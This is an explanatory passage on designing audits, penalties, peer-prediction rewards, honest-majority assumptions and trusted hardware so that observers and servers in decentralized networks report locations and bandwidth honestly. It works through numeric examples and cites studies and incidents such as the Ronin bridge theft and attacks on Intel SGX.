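This is the earlier deterrence rule for an audit that makes no mistakes. For a lie that gains $10, cutting the audit rate from one claim in ten to one in a hundred raises the necessary penalty from $100 to $1,000. If each audit visit costs $200, the lower rate also saves $18 per claim, which makes large penalties attractive. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about paying people to label data. A designer who punishes harshly enough can check very few tasks, but in most real applications the designer can't push a worker's pay below zero.

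A network can confiscate only what the source has deposited or is still owed. If it withholds the source's earnings until the audit period ends, a liar who is caught also loses the gain. The condition then becomes aF > (1 − a)g, or a > g/(g + F). The table shows how often the designer must audit when she can confiscate at most $1,000.

| Value of the lie | If a caught liar keeps the gain | If a caught liar loses the gain |
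|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1% | 1% |
| $100 | 10% | 9% |
| $1,000 | no rate is enough | 50% |
| $10,000 | no rate is enough | 91% |

Holding back payment matters most for valuable lies, but when a lie is worth more than a few thousand dollars, the designer is already auditing nearly everything. Providers who fail audits by bad luck, as in the earlier example, make the problem worse.

For a coalition, g is the members' total gain and F is the total that the designer can confiscate from them. If the source and six observers have each deposited $1,000 and all seven vouch for a false location, one successful audit costs them $7,000. Each sybil therefore adds to what its owner can lose in an audit, provided that each one needs a deposit and the audit proves that it lied.

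Auditors can be bribed too. A liar who faces a $1,000 penalty would pay the auditor nearly that much to change her findings, and more if being caught also means losing the gain from the lie. Raising the penalty so that fewer audits are needed therefore also raises the bribe the auditor can expect.

An audit must also detect what the observers couldn't. A trusted machine that times the server from one city is only another observer, and the source can delay its replies to that machine too. A company that knows the date of a visit can also rent a server in Frankfurt for the day, just as the Tor relays described earlier reserved their capacity for tests.

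### Auditing the observers

The designer can use trusted checks on the observers rather than the source. Zarkoob and colleagues model students who decide whether to spend effort on grading an assignment, which a teaching assistant sometimes grades as well. A student earns a reward R if the assistant checks her and their grades match, and nothing otherwise. Her grade affects her reward only through the comparison with the assistant, so honesty can be her best strategy whatever the other students do. When it is, honesty by all students is the only equilibrium.

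The effort has to be worth her while. Applied to the first peer-prediction example, where tests are right 80% of the time and good and poor connections are equally common, an observer matches a trusted test 68% of the time if she runs her own and 50% if she guesses. If a test costs her c, the designer must check her with probability of at least

c/(0.18R)

With a ten-cent test and a $1 reward, the designer must check 56% of reports. A $5 reward lowers that to 11%. If the designer can offer at most 50 cents, even checking every report isn't enough. Zarkoob and colleagues treat the reward as fixed because a teacher can devote only a limited share of a course grade to peer review.

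They show that the designer can save work by letting the chance of a check depend on the report. Suppose 80% of connections are good, tests are right 90% of the time, and a test costs 4% of the reward. With one checking rate for all reports, the designer has to check half of them. With their method, she needs to check only 29% of "poor" reports and 10% of "good" ones, or 15% overall. An observer who skips the test and reports "good", the more likely answer, is then less likely to be checked and so less likely to be rewarded.

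When several students grade the same assignment, the best scheme sometimes leaves one of them unchecked even though the assistant has already graded that assignment. Checking all of them against the assistant's grade would take no extra grading on that assignment, but it would distort the difference between the checking rates and mean more work overall.

*Mechanical TA 2* (2021) describes a peer-grading system that uses such checks. A teaching assistant regrades an assignment and then scores each student's review of it on a ten-point scale. The system picks assignments at random by default, but an instructor can target high grades, and assistants can look for reviewers who disagree. In an open network, looking for disagreement would catch careless observers but miss colluders, because their reports agree.

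### When peer prediction makes things worse

Gao and colleagues compare two schemes that check some reports against the truth. One scores the unchecked reports against other observers' reports, while the simpler one pays a fixed amount for each unchecked report. They find that the simpler scheme needs no more checks, and generally fewer, and gives a stronger guarantee.

Their argument starts from the fact that people can observe more than one signal. A student who should judge an essay's quality can also see its length and count its spelling mistakes, which takes almost no effort. If all students grade by length, their grades agree better than careful grades would. Gao and colleagues prove that a payment rule based only on people's reports, without information about how the signals are distributed, cannot guarantee that careful honesty always pays everyone best, because it cannot distinguish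 which signal is being rewarded. A later summary, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020), adds that students needn't agree on one superficial feature, because combining several would lead them to similar grades.

Observers of a server also have a cheap signal, because they can look up its internet address in a public database of locations instead of timing its replies. Suppose the question is whether the server is in Frankfurt. All lookups give the same answer, which agrees with a trusted test half the time. Timing tests cost ten cents each and agree with each other, and with the trusted test, 80% of the time. A match pays $1.

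If unchecked reports earn a fixed fee, an observer's incentive to test comes only from the checks. Testing raises the observer's chance of matching a trusted test by 30 percentage points, so the observer prefers to test once the designer checks a third of the reports, whatever the other observers do.

Suppose an unchecked report earns $1 if it matches another observer's. Observers who use the database always match each other, while an observer among them who runs a real test matches only half the time, so the checks must also make up for that loss. The designer must check 60% of reports before the honest equilibrium pays more than the database equilibrium, and 75% before a lone observer would give up the database.

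Gao and colleagues show that every applicable peer-prediction method they know of has this drawback, though for some of them the result requires a mild condition on the scoring rule. Peer prediction rewards people for doing what the group does, so when the group is lazy, the checks have to counteract that reward. Gao and colleagues also ran the simpler kind of scheme in a large class over three years and report that it worked well.

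Xu and colleagues say that they refute this conclusion, "or at least qualify" it, citing simulations in which peer prediction motivated effort about as well as checking 20% of tasks. But unlike Gao and colleagues, they ask how much the designer must pay to keep people working at a given level when everyone else already does. They also assume that people truthfully report what they find. Peer prediction can save money when the designer is confident that observers start out honest. If the designer fears that they will all settle on the database, there is more reason to follow Gao and colleagues, who count only the checks and ignore the cost of the rewards.

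Both sides assume that the trusted evaluator gets an unbiased view of what it evaluates. That is reasonable for an essay, which is the same whether the teacher or the students read it, but a server can delay its replies to any machine that times it.

### Assuming that most observers are honest

Many systems assume that dishonest observers make up less than some share of the total, often a third or a half, instead of using audits or incentives for honesty. Their rules let the honest observers determine the result as long as that assumption holds. Proof of Backhaul, FlashFlow and BFT-PoLoc, the systems described earlier for measuring bandwidth and location, all take this approach in some form.

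An honest majority is neither necessary nor sufficient for the tasks in this section. Success at location depends on where the honest observers are, as the sybil examples showed, so three can be enough and sixty out of a hundred can be too few. For steering, an honest share of 60% would stop the swap in the agreement example, but stopping observers from always saying "high" takes 62.5%.

The assumption is also about people, but the system counts keys or accounts. Ronin, a blockchain built for the game Axie Infinity, had a bridge that released funds when five of nine validators signed. In March 2022, attackers used five signatures to take about $600 million. Four of the validators belonged to the game's developer, Sky Mavis. The fifth belonged to a separate organisation, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period some months earlier and had never withdrawn the permission.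 The attackers could therefore get all five signatures by breaking into one company.

Even independent observers may lie if lying pays. Assuming that only a limited number are corrupt doesn't explain what keeps the others honest. If a source would gain $10,000 from a false location and needs six observers to confirm it, the source can offer each of them more than $1,600. Audits and deposits can make that offer less attractive, but then the designer is relying on the audits to produce the honest majority.

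### Trusted hardware

Another option is to trust a chip instead of its owner. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or alter, and can sign a statement that the program is an approved one. If an observer's timing software runs this way, she can't simply type in a false reading.

But the owner has physical control of the machine and the most to gain from breaking the protection. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract the signing keys from Intel's version of this technology, SGX, which allowed them to forge such statements. Intel issued updates. In 2025, another group published WireTap, an attack that extracts a signing key using a device placed between the processor and its memory. They built the device for less than $1,000. They also explained how a provider on Crust, a network that pays people to store files, could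 use a stolen key to forge proofs of storage. Intel says SGX isn't designed to withstand that kind of physical attack.

At that price, breaking one machine may cost less than an attacker can gain from a single lie, and the attacker can use the stolen key to sign for any number of nonexistent machines until someone revokes it. A network can limit the damage by accepting only one identity per key and combining the chips with audits and deposits.

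Even if nobody has broken a secure chip, it signs only what reaches it. The owner of an observer's machine can delay incoming messages before they reach the protected program, which makes the source look farther away. The chip may also not reveal where the machine is, as with Helium's hotspots. On the source's side, the company controls the cable and can delay every reply after the chip has signed it. Secure chips in the observers' machines can stop invented readings, but the machines still have to surround the source, and somebody has to confirm where they are.
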